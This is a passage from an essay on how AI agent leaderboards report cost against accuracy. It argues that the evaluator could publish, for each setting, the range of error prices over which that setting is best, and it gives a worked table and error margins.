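The argument for a single number is that a buyer ends up with one system, and software that picks a setting automatically needs a rule. If no price per error is stated, people apply unstated ones, which can be inconsistent. Suppose two teams in a company have similar queries. One chooses A's 2-cent setting, which makes sense only if an error costs less than 33 cents. The other chooses B's 10-cent setting, which makes sense only if an error costs more than 50 cents. If the teams have equal numbers of queries, the company pays an average of 6 cents per query for 83% accuracy. It could get 84% for the same money by sending two-thirds of the queries to A's 4-cent setting and the rest to B's 10-cent setting.

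Marking systems as on or off the frontier doesn't help much with such choices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for one programming scaffold, *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, lists 12 models and counts three of the runs as Pareto-optimal. A model just below the hull gets the same mark as one far below it, and a buyer still has to choose among the three Pareto-optimal runs.

The case against reporting a single number is that it applies the same price for accuracy to every reader. If a leaderboard reports costs and accuracies, readers can calculate the weighted sum at their own price. They can't recover the accuracies from an AIQ or a harmonic mean alone, or use it to redo the comparison when a provider halves its prices. Princeton's website adds that an agent can cost 100 times more while being only 1% better, and that a ranking by accuracy alone hides the difference in cost.

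Both sides can have most of what they want if the evaluator publishes each point with the range of prices over which it is best. The slopes of the hull's edges give these ranges, much as cost curves do for classifiers. The ranges for A and B together are as follows.

| Price of error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 1.7 cents | Leave the query unanswered |
| 1.7 to 7.1 cents | A at 1 cent, 60% |
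| 7.1 to 33.3 cents | A at 2 cents, 74% |
| 33.3 to 50 cents | A at 4 cents, 80% |
| Over 50 cents | B at 10 cents, 92% |

Readers need only a rough idea of their own price to use this table, and the evaluator hasn't chosen one for them. The boundaries are estimates, so they should come with error margins. If each accuracy came from a separate sample of 200 questions, the 12-point gap between the two top settings would have a standard error of 3.4 points. Increasing or decreasing the gap by one standard error would move the last boundary from 50 cents to 39 or 70 cents, respectively.
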